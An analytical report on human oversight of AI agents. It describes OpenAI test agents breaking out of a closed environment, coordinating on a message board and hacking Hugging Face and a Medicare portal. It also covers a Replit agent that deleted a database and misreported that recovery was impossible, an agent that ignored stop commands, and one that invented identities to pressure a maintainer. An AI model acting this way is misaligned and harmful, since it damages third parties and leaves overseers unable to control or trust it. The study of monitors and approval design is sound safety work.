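| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
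| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI therefore recognised its part in the intrusion nine days after it began, and four days after the victim had announced it.

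One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were getting onto the open internet (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June worked out that agents were using the software service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had led to this. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, people who had seen a milder version of the failure did not pass the lesson on to those who needed it.

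### Why an alarm during a hacking test looked normal

The test behind the alert of 27 June measured how well agents could break into software. Staff expected the agents to behave like hackers, so a network scan from the test seemed to have an innocent explanation. This is a likely reason for the advice to let the test continue, though OpenAI's report gives none. The scan was still a warning, because each agent had a particular program to attack and the surrounding network was not part of the exercise.

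By 5 July responders had much stronger evidence. They had found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with add-ons that let the agents run their own commands. They treated the problem as a compromised service. They blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew a shared password and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI then resumed the tests. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet about three hours later, according to OpenAI's log.

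The repair had closed one gap, but the agents were still looking for others. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the July intrusion "primarily as a security issue". It later attributed the intrusion to misalignment, in which an AI system takes actions its users did not intend. The first label probably affected who heard about the problem, because a security team can repair a server without asking the people who train the models why their agents attacked it. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour does not always fit its existing incident categories and may need several specialist teams at once.

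Some of the signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The first message on the board, on 12 May, for example, was only a request for a missing file. OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much staff should have seen. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote "should have". The stronger wording is fair for 5 July because, whatever staff thought of the messages, they knew by then that agents had taken control of a service inside the supposedly closed environment.

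### Safeguards left out of the test

OpenAI ran the test without several protections that its commercial products include. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and without a second AI model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not use it on these tests.

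Only some of these omissions helped the test, because a filter that blocks attacks changes the agent's score but a monitor that only alerts staff does not. OpenAI had relied on the closed environment to make up for the missing safeguards. Once staff learned on 5 July that agents could break out of their restrictions, they had much less reason to run the test without those safeguards.

In its own experiment, designed after the incident, OpenAI tested some of the protections that had been missing. It found that the instructions and software ChatGPT customers get could reduce the agents' tendency to attack the systems around them by a factor of more than 100.

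Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, disputed that the AI had gone rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He is right about the safeguards, but his claim that the system had followed specific instructions is harder to accept. METR found that the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its assigned target, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

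### What a later monitor would have caught

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents' breach of Hugging Face began early on 11 July. METR could not check this claim under its agreement with OpenAI.

A monitor plausibly would have noticed something, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. METR found that they tried to disguise their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its searches of old records, and it does not explain how much of that knowledge went into the monitor behind the claim. A monitor will usually do better on an event that its designers have already studied. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often the monitor raises false alarms.

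Staff received the alert of 27 June and traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A system that paged them would therefore not have been enough by itself.

### Half an hour to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's remedy therefore also specifies what staff must do after an alert. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

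In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. Staff therefore do not have to understand the fault before they act, as with a good stop switch.

The alert of 19 July gives an idea of what the rule could achieve. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, and took control of a machine that ran part of OpenAI's research systems. With a similar 30-minute limit, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents got the secrets. (That alert came from a conventional security tool, not from the software that reads agents' reasoning.)

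The rule is still a procedural control, so it depends on someone answering the page. When OpenAI published its report, it was still building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responded, and tools to find and halt every run of a given test quickly. Events in July suggest that it needs those tools. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version that was still running.

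False alarms could weaken the rule too. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a monitor wrongly issued its most severe alert for one harmless agent in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce about 20 false alerts. Staff would have to disprove each one within half an hour or interrupt the research. After enough interruptions, they might accept weaker proof that an alert is false.

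OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These rules matter as much as the time limit, because the restart on 7 July gave the agents a second chance.

OpenAI also paused its own training more broadly. It suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that the pause had been costly and had delayed its research. Similar expense and delays could tempt a company to restart too early.

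### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, but they very rarely held back because of it.

Some agents that hesitated looked to other agents for permission. OpenAI describes one that paused because its task did not authorise it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. These refusals would have been useful warnings, but no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, so staff had no automatic way to learn of them.

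OpenAI set many of the terms of the inquiry. The investigators spent six days at its offices over three visits, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, although METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

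The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

METR took no payment but disclosed a conflict of interest. It relies on good relations with AI companies and knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

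The inquiry's agreed scope is what most limits its ability to explain why staff did not act. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. The investigators therefore did not assess the advice of 27 June or the decision to restart. An accident agency such as the NTSB or the BEA would have treated both as central questions.

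METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". That is a reasonable description of the inquiry into the agents' behaviour, since the investigators saw a great deal of evidence and twice obtained more. But OpenAI is still the main source on its own staff's decisions. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but they were working on its behalf.

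The commentator thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the incident "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" because the agents had operated for days without human monitoring. OpenAI's later timeline supports much of this criticism, but it also shows that staff had received two alerts before the intrusion and investigated both, so the problem went beyond a lack of monitoring.

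### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its older records and found that its agents had broken into other systems. One was a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An agent had got into it about a week before the 27 June alert, while researching medical spending online. The task required internet access, so the agent could not have done it in a closed environment.

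According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. In the Medicare portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings. It also created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the Australian government described the impact as low.

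The same article draws on e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. They make it possible to separate the delays at OpenAI from those in the government.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
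| Services Australia notices the e-mail | 11 September | 84 |
| It confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first 54 days, but it chose to wait the next 29. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Meanwhile, the weakness remained open to anyone else who found it. Kwon also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail.

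That e-mail went to a public address for security tips. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explains that staff saw the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia, like OpenAI, initially treated the event as a security problem and was slow to involve anyone else. When the minister's office asked on 19 September whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity replied that nobody had, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

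Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the break-in in late September and set up a taskforce to review it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. At the October hearing, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

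The Australian government is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. A legal deadline would give companies less discretion over when to report, but it would not help with a break-in that the company had not yet discovered. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is far quicker than 83 days, but the monitoring had apparently not prevented the hack.

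## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Nobody approved the individual actions of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Many commercial agents, however, show the user what they are about to do and wait for approval before running a command or sending a message. The user has final authority over each of these actions and, unlike a Patriot crew, has no time limit for deciding.

Users approve almost every request. This is usually the right answer because most requests are harmless, but it gives users little reason to read the next one carefully, and so approval fatigue develops. Approval can also fail because the agent never asks for it, as happened in two of the best-known incidents.

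### How an agent asks for permission

An agent built on a language model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and starts again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions, so that software can also hold an action back until a person agrees. This checkpoint is an interlock, because the action cannot go ahead without an answer.

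Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the best-documented example. In its manual mode, it asks the user for approval before it runs commands or changes files, but it can read and search files without asking. Users can also write standing rules for commands they no longer want to be asked about, or turn off the requests completely.

A newer setting called auto mode gives most of this work to a filter, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Changes to files inside the user's project go ahead unchecked, since the user can review them later. Riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a second AI model that compares each action with what the user asked for. This model does not see the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to give permission. When the filter blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer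 way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user takes over the decisions again.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Many users will therefore review an action only when the filter flags it or the agent asks them directly.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

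In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the SaaStr community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped the application's live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

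Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in his conversation with the agent. The agent could still change the live database, and no software checked whether a freeze was in force. The freeze was therefore a procedural control that depended on a language model following it every time. Replit could have built an interlock by keeping the agent away from live data or by making the database refuse the agent's changes until Lemkin confirmed them.

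A second control, restoring an earlier version of the database, did work. The agent told Lemkin that this was impossible in his case, but he tried it anyway and recovered the records. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up his only remedy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan work without changing anything.

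### The e-mail agent that went on deleting

Summer Yue directs research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without confirmation and continued after she told it from her phone to stop. She wrote on X that she had to run to the computer hosting the agent to stop it.

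Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. She believed the summary had left out her instruction to confirm first. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox too small to cause this problem, and that success had made her overconfident.

Her messages telling it to stop had a similar weakness, because the agent received them as more text to process. A stop switch has to act on the program itself, however the model responds to the conversation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the lesson that an instruction in ordinary language may not be enforced, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

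Yue could see what was happening and wanted to stop it, but had no way to do so until she reached the computer. Approval fatigue was not a factor in this case.

### What users do with the requests

When an agent asks for permission, users nearly always approve. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93 percent of its requests, and later reported 97 percent. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because if 99 percent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may find plans more interesting to read, or have more opinions about how to do a job than about whether a single command is safe.

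Users' settings are better evidence that they find approval requests a burden. In June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

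Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise agents with experience. In its account, beginners check each step in advance and so have little need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading of the same figures, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate almost doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt about 91 turns in 100.

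The interruption rate is hard to treat as a measure of vigilance because users interrupted for many reasons. In about a third of cases, they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic also used an AI model to sort the reasons, and Anthropic's comparison was between newer users and more experienced ones, who may have been different kinds of people from the start.

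People supervised agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models less closely on harder tasks. Of the agents' actions, 87 percent showed some human involvement on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, although the typical run still lasted only 45 seconds.

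### How well reviewers catch a bad action

Experimenters can measure how many dangerous actions people miss by planting some. Usage data cannot show this, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions there were. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour was under observation. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Auto mode's filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

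Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far, but something other than fatigue could explain part of the drop if the people who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 requests.

The company that ran this experiment was about to replace manual approval with its own filter, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked on other people's projects in an artificial environment, and had less to lose than an engineer with access to a live database. Careful professionals would probably do better than the testers' 13.6 percent. Anthropic itself had earlier described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

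It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

People without a software background did better in Yan's experiment. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 94 percent of the necessary actions but only 40 percent of those that went too far (96 of 238), so they were clearly reading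 the requests.

Among the many differences between the two experiments, the frequency of bad requests probably matters a good deal. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of the 18 requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers met a single bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use. The bad requests in Yan's study were also milder, and some were debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but few people would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

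Yan also tested whether it helps to let people set rules before they are busy. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. When asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went too far. Some had said beforehand that the assistant should never do certain things, but they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that later came up for a decision.

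Overall, this group blocked fewer unwanted actions than the people who had to approve everything. Yan could not establish why, because the study compared whole designs and this group saw requests only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". Participants may have felt that they had already made the important decision when they wrote the rules. They felt just as much in control as the others.

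### Finished work that looks right

Reviewers also have to judge work that an agent has completed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and an agent to do the coding. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, contained an error that made it fail the automatic checks on two, and passed the checks but broke one of the requirements on the other two. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

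The reviewers found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results, or 39 percent. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who caught an error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking, so a supervisor who judged reviewers by how busy they looked would have been misled.

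Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that an operator needs to know the work itself, not just the machine that does it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden error came straight after a task on which the checks had failed, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence. It agrees with what regular users of AI told the same researchers in interviews. One said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it", and they went back to checking.

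### Fifty hours of reading a day

Even reviewers who never got tired would run out of time. Suppose an organisation's agents make 1,000 requests a day and reading each one properly takes three minutes. Reading them all would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. If a filter picks out a tenth of them for review, one person can read those in five hours. Without a filter, reviewers can keep up only by reading faster. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request, and at that pace one person could get through 1,000 in a little over two hours.

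The reviewer never sees the harmful actions that a filter misses. Anthropic tested its filter on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let through 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

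The filter works in two stages. The first, a quick check similar to the filter in the calculation above, flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. The second stage examines the flagged actions more closely. It reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent.

An organisation with a human reviewer could have him read only the requests that a quick check flags. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the check would flag about 93, including nine of the dangerous ones, and he could read them all in under five hours. About one in ten of the requests he read would then deserve a refusal, instead of one in a hundred, so he would have more reason to stay alert.

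The person approving commands would still have to be good at it. Anthropic's experiment recorded what a filter and a person each did with the same 1,053 commands, which makes it possible to compare two ways of combining them.

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the filter and the tester | 137 |
| The filter only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

If either the filter or the tester could block a command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the filter alone. If the filter only flagged commands and the tester decided, they would have stopped 137, because both had to get it right. The second figure assumes that testers would treat a flagged command like any other, when they would surely look harder at it. But they would have to improve enormously to match a filter that blocks commands itself. When a person is worse than the filter at catching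 bad commands, requiring them to confirm each command the filter flags makes the system less safe.

### A maintainer who refused

Reviewers sometimes resist pressure. Anyone may read open-source software and propose changes to it, but the maintainers who look after it decide which changes to accept. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has reported a case in which an AI agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, who refused to give in.

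One refusal cannot show how often reviewers resist, but maintainers have some advantages over the user of a coding agent. A proposed change stays out of the project unless someone accepts it, so a maintainer who is busy or unsure can safely do nothing. The user of a coding agent delays his own work each time he refuses. Maintainers can also take their time over a change, and in Dissanayake's experiment the people who caught hidden errors had generally spent longer on the task.

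Supporters invented by an AI agent imitate the kind of crowd that can sway people in the conformity experiments. Several supporters invented by the same agent provide no more evidence than one, just like Petrov's five alerts, which all came from a single satellite. A maintainer who judges the change itself does not need to work out which supporters are real.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

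The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

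None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. An ordinary coding or e-mail assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the agents Lemkin and Yue were using.

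### Critics who call the duty hollow

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) objects that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically can. The user of an agent has to pursue his own goal while judging each step, tracking the plan and foreseeing what could go wrong. The agent also produces material faster than he can read it. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs.

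Companies train models partly on people's reactions to them, so if tired users approve actions they should have refused, a later model may learn that such actions are acceptable.

The position paper argues from earlier research and does not test its claim. The experiments support the first part of that claim, that people make poor approval decisions when they receive many requests and few are dangerous. Each experiment lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether people lose skill over months of supervising agents. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing their first-round results, fixing 51 percent of the hidden errors in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first.

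Awareness of automation bias looks like the weakest duty in Article 14, because people in earlier experiments followed wrong advice even after an explicit warning or hours of training. The rest of the article is more demanding than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It requires effective oversight, and an approval button that people press 97 percent of the time might not qualify. Regulators could make "effective" more concrete by asking companies to plant dangerous requests and report how many their reviewers catch, as Anthropic did.

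Mitchell and her colleagues want to keep human oversight. They ask developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments and to help users regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and let them keep practising the work itself, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators.

### Fewer decisions, graded by what is at stake

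If attention is scarce, it makes sense to focus it on actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. Many users already think this way. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said their decisions depended on an action's scope and risk. They also cared whether they could reverse it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when an agent changes its plan and make important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

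Graded review could save a lot of time. In Anthropic's study of agents built by other companies, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for the 1,000 daily requests, a person would have to read only eight, which would take 24 minutes. Reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown during which the user can cancel them, as Yan suggests, or the user could undo them afterwards. She also proposes that software learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. A user who keeps approving messages to one colleague could stop receiving requests about that colleague, but would still receive one before the agent wrote to a stranger.

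A person or program has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and this is difficult. Anthropic's 0.8 percent is an AI model's estimate from single actions seen largely out of context. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, and an agent can be wrong about that, as Replit's was. Reading private messages changes nothing on the computer, but nobody can undo the disclosure. Many small, reversible changes can also add up to damage that takes weeks to repair, particularly if nobody notices until the backups are gone.

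Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to make them earlier. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their supervising before the agent acted. They limited what it could do and worked out a plan with it, then watched it work and reviewed the result. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that they pay most attention at the planning stage.

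A plan only predicts what an agent will do, but according to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers tend to treat it as a faithful account. Yue had also agreed on a plan with her agent, under which it would delete nothing until she approved. Approving a plan protects the user only if the software stops the agent from departing from it.

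## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they apply to AI

The people in these cases had between half a minute and six weeks to act. Some mistakenly doubted a machine's correct output, while others trusted output that was wrong.

| Case | What the operator saw | Time to act | What pulled him from the right action | Was the machine right? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
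| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A high water level and more than 100 alarms | About two hours | Training that stressed the danger of too much water | Yes, the automatic cooling was | Clearer instruments; procedures that start from symptoms |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five launches on the computer, none on the satellite picture | Under half an hour | Instructions to rely on the computer, which he resisted | No | Apparently, a second satellite with a different view |
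| Chernobyl, 1986 | A reactor steady at low power, with no current figure for the margin | About 20 minutes | A delayed test | No, the shutdown rods probably fed the surge | Rods that stay partly inserted; a bypass that needs two keys |
| Hillsborough, 1989 | A dangerous crush at the turnstiles | About 20 minutes | The danger to people outside | No machine involved | Seats in place of standing terraces at top grounds |
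| Dallas storms, 1997 | A storm, and often another aircraft flying through it | Minutes | Other crews' example; a late flight | No machine involved | No accident to prompt a change |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Opposite instructions from the controller and TCAS | About 35 seconds | The controller spoke first | Yes | A rule that TCAS comes before the controller |
| Patriot, 2003 | A missile on the display | Under a minute | Training to fire early and trust the system | No | More checks before firing |
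| Air France 447, 2009 | No reliable speeds, then a stall warning | Under a minute to prevent the stall | Surprise; no practice at flying by hand at that height | The stall warning was, until it fell silent | New speed sensors; more stall training |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trades that nobody could explain | 45 minutes | Suspicion of the new code; no tested stop switch | No | A fine, in the first case under the SEC's risk-control rule |
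| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | A nose that kept dropping, and several alarms | 6 to 11 minutes | Little or no knowledge of MCAS | No | Software that compares both sensors; simulator practice |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A network scan, then an administrator account under the agents' control | Six weeks | A test in which hacking looked normal | The alerts were, the agents were not | Half an hour to disprove an alert or pause the work |
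| Approving agents' commands, 2025–26 | A long run of mostly harmless requests | No limit | Habit | Nearly always | A filter that decides most requests |

### More trust, less trust or neither

More trust in the machine would have helped at Three Mile Island and Überlingen. It would also have helped the pilots of Flight 447 while their stall warning was sounding, and the staff at OpenAI who explained away a true alert. Less trust would have helped the Patriot crews and the people who approve dangerous commands. In the other accidents that involved a machine, trust hardly mattered. Knight's staff and the 737 MAX pilots were already trying to stop the machine but could not do so in time, and the operator at Chernobyl pressed a shutdown button that made things worse.

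Operators also seldom deal with just one machine. The crew at Three Mile Island overrode the automatic pumps because they trusted a gauge. They needed to know which of their sources was unreliable that morning, and advice to trust automation either more or less would not have helped.

An organisation can lead its operators to trust an automated system too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army, whose Patriot crews tended to defer to the system, with the US Navy, which taught crews of its Aegis ships to favour human judgement. The crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, misreported correct data from the system.

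Lack of time is a good reason to settle in advance who decides, but having plenty of time does not make people doubt a machine. Kahn and colleagues describe a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Managers had years to consider whether a software fault was more likely than theft by hundreds of postmasters.

### Perrow: complexity and tight coupling

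In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make serious accidents unavoidable in some systems. One is complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that events follow each other quickly and leave little room to pause or make repairs. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody can work out in time. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

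He also saw a conflict in how to manage such a system. Its complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, but its tight coupling requires drilled responses that nobody stops to question. Pilots who get a TCAS advisory have to obey it at once, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island needed to stop and think.

Knight Capital best fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents. An old function, a reused marker and one server without the new code were each harmless alone, but together they nearly bankrupted the firm in 45 minutes. Hillsborough fits badly, because the crush outside was foreseeable with 10,100 people having to enter through seven turnstiles. OpenAI had weeks of slack, whereas the theory concerns systems with little. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor triggered software that worked as designed, and Perrow distinguished such single-component failures from normal accidents.

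Even Three Mile Island is a disputed example. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that ordinary management failures explain it, above all the failure to pass on information. His case is strong. The same sequence had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, so the manufacturer should have expected the combination of faults that surprised the operators.

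### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. They found constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge when work became hectic. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if he sees a danger, without asking a superior. The Washington Metro controller who feared for his job worked under the opposite arrangement.

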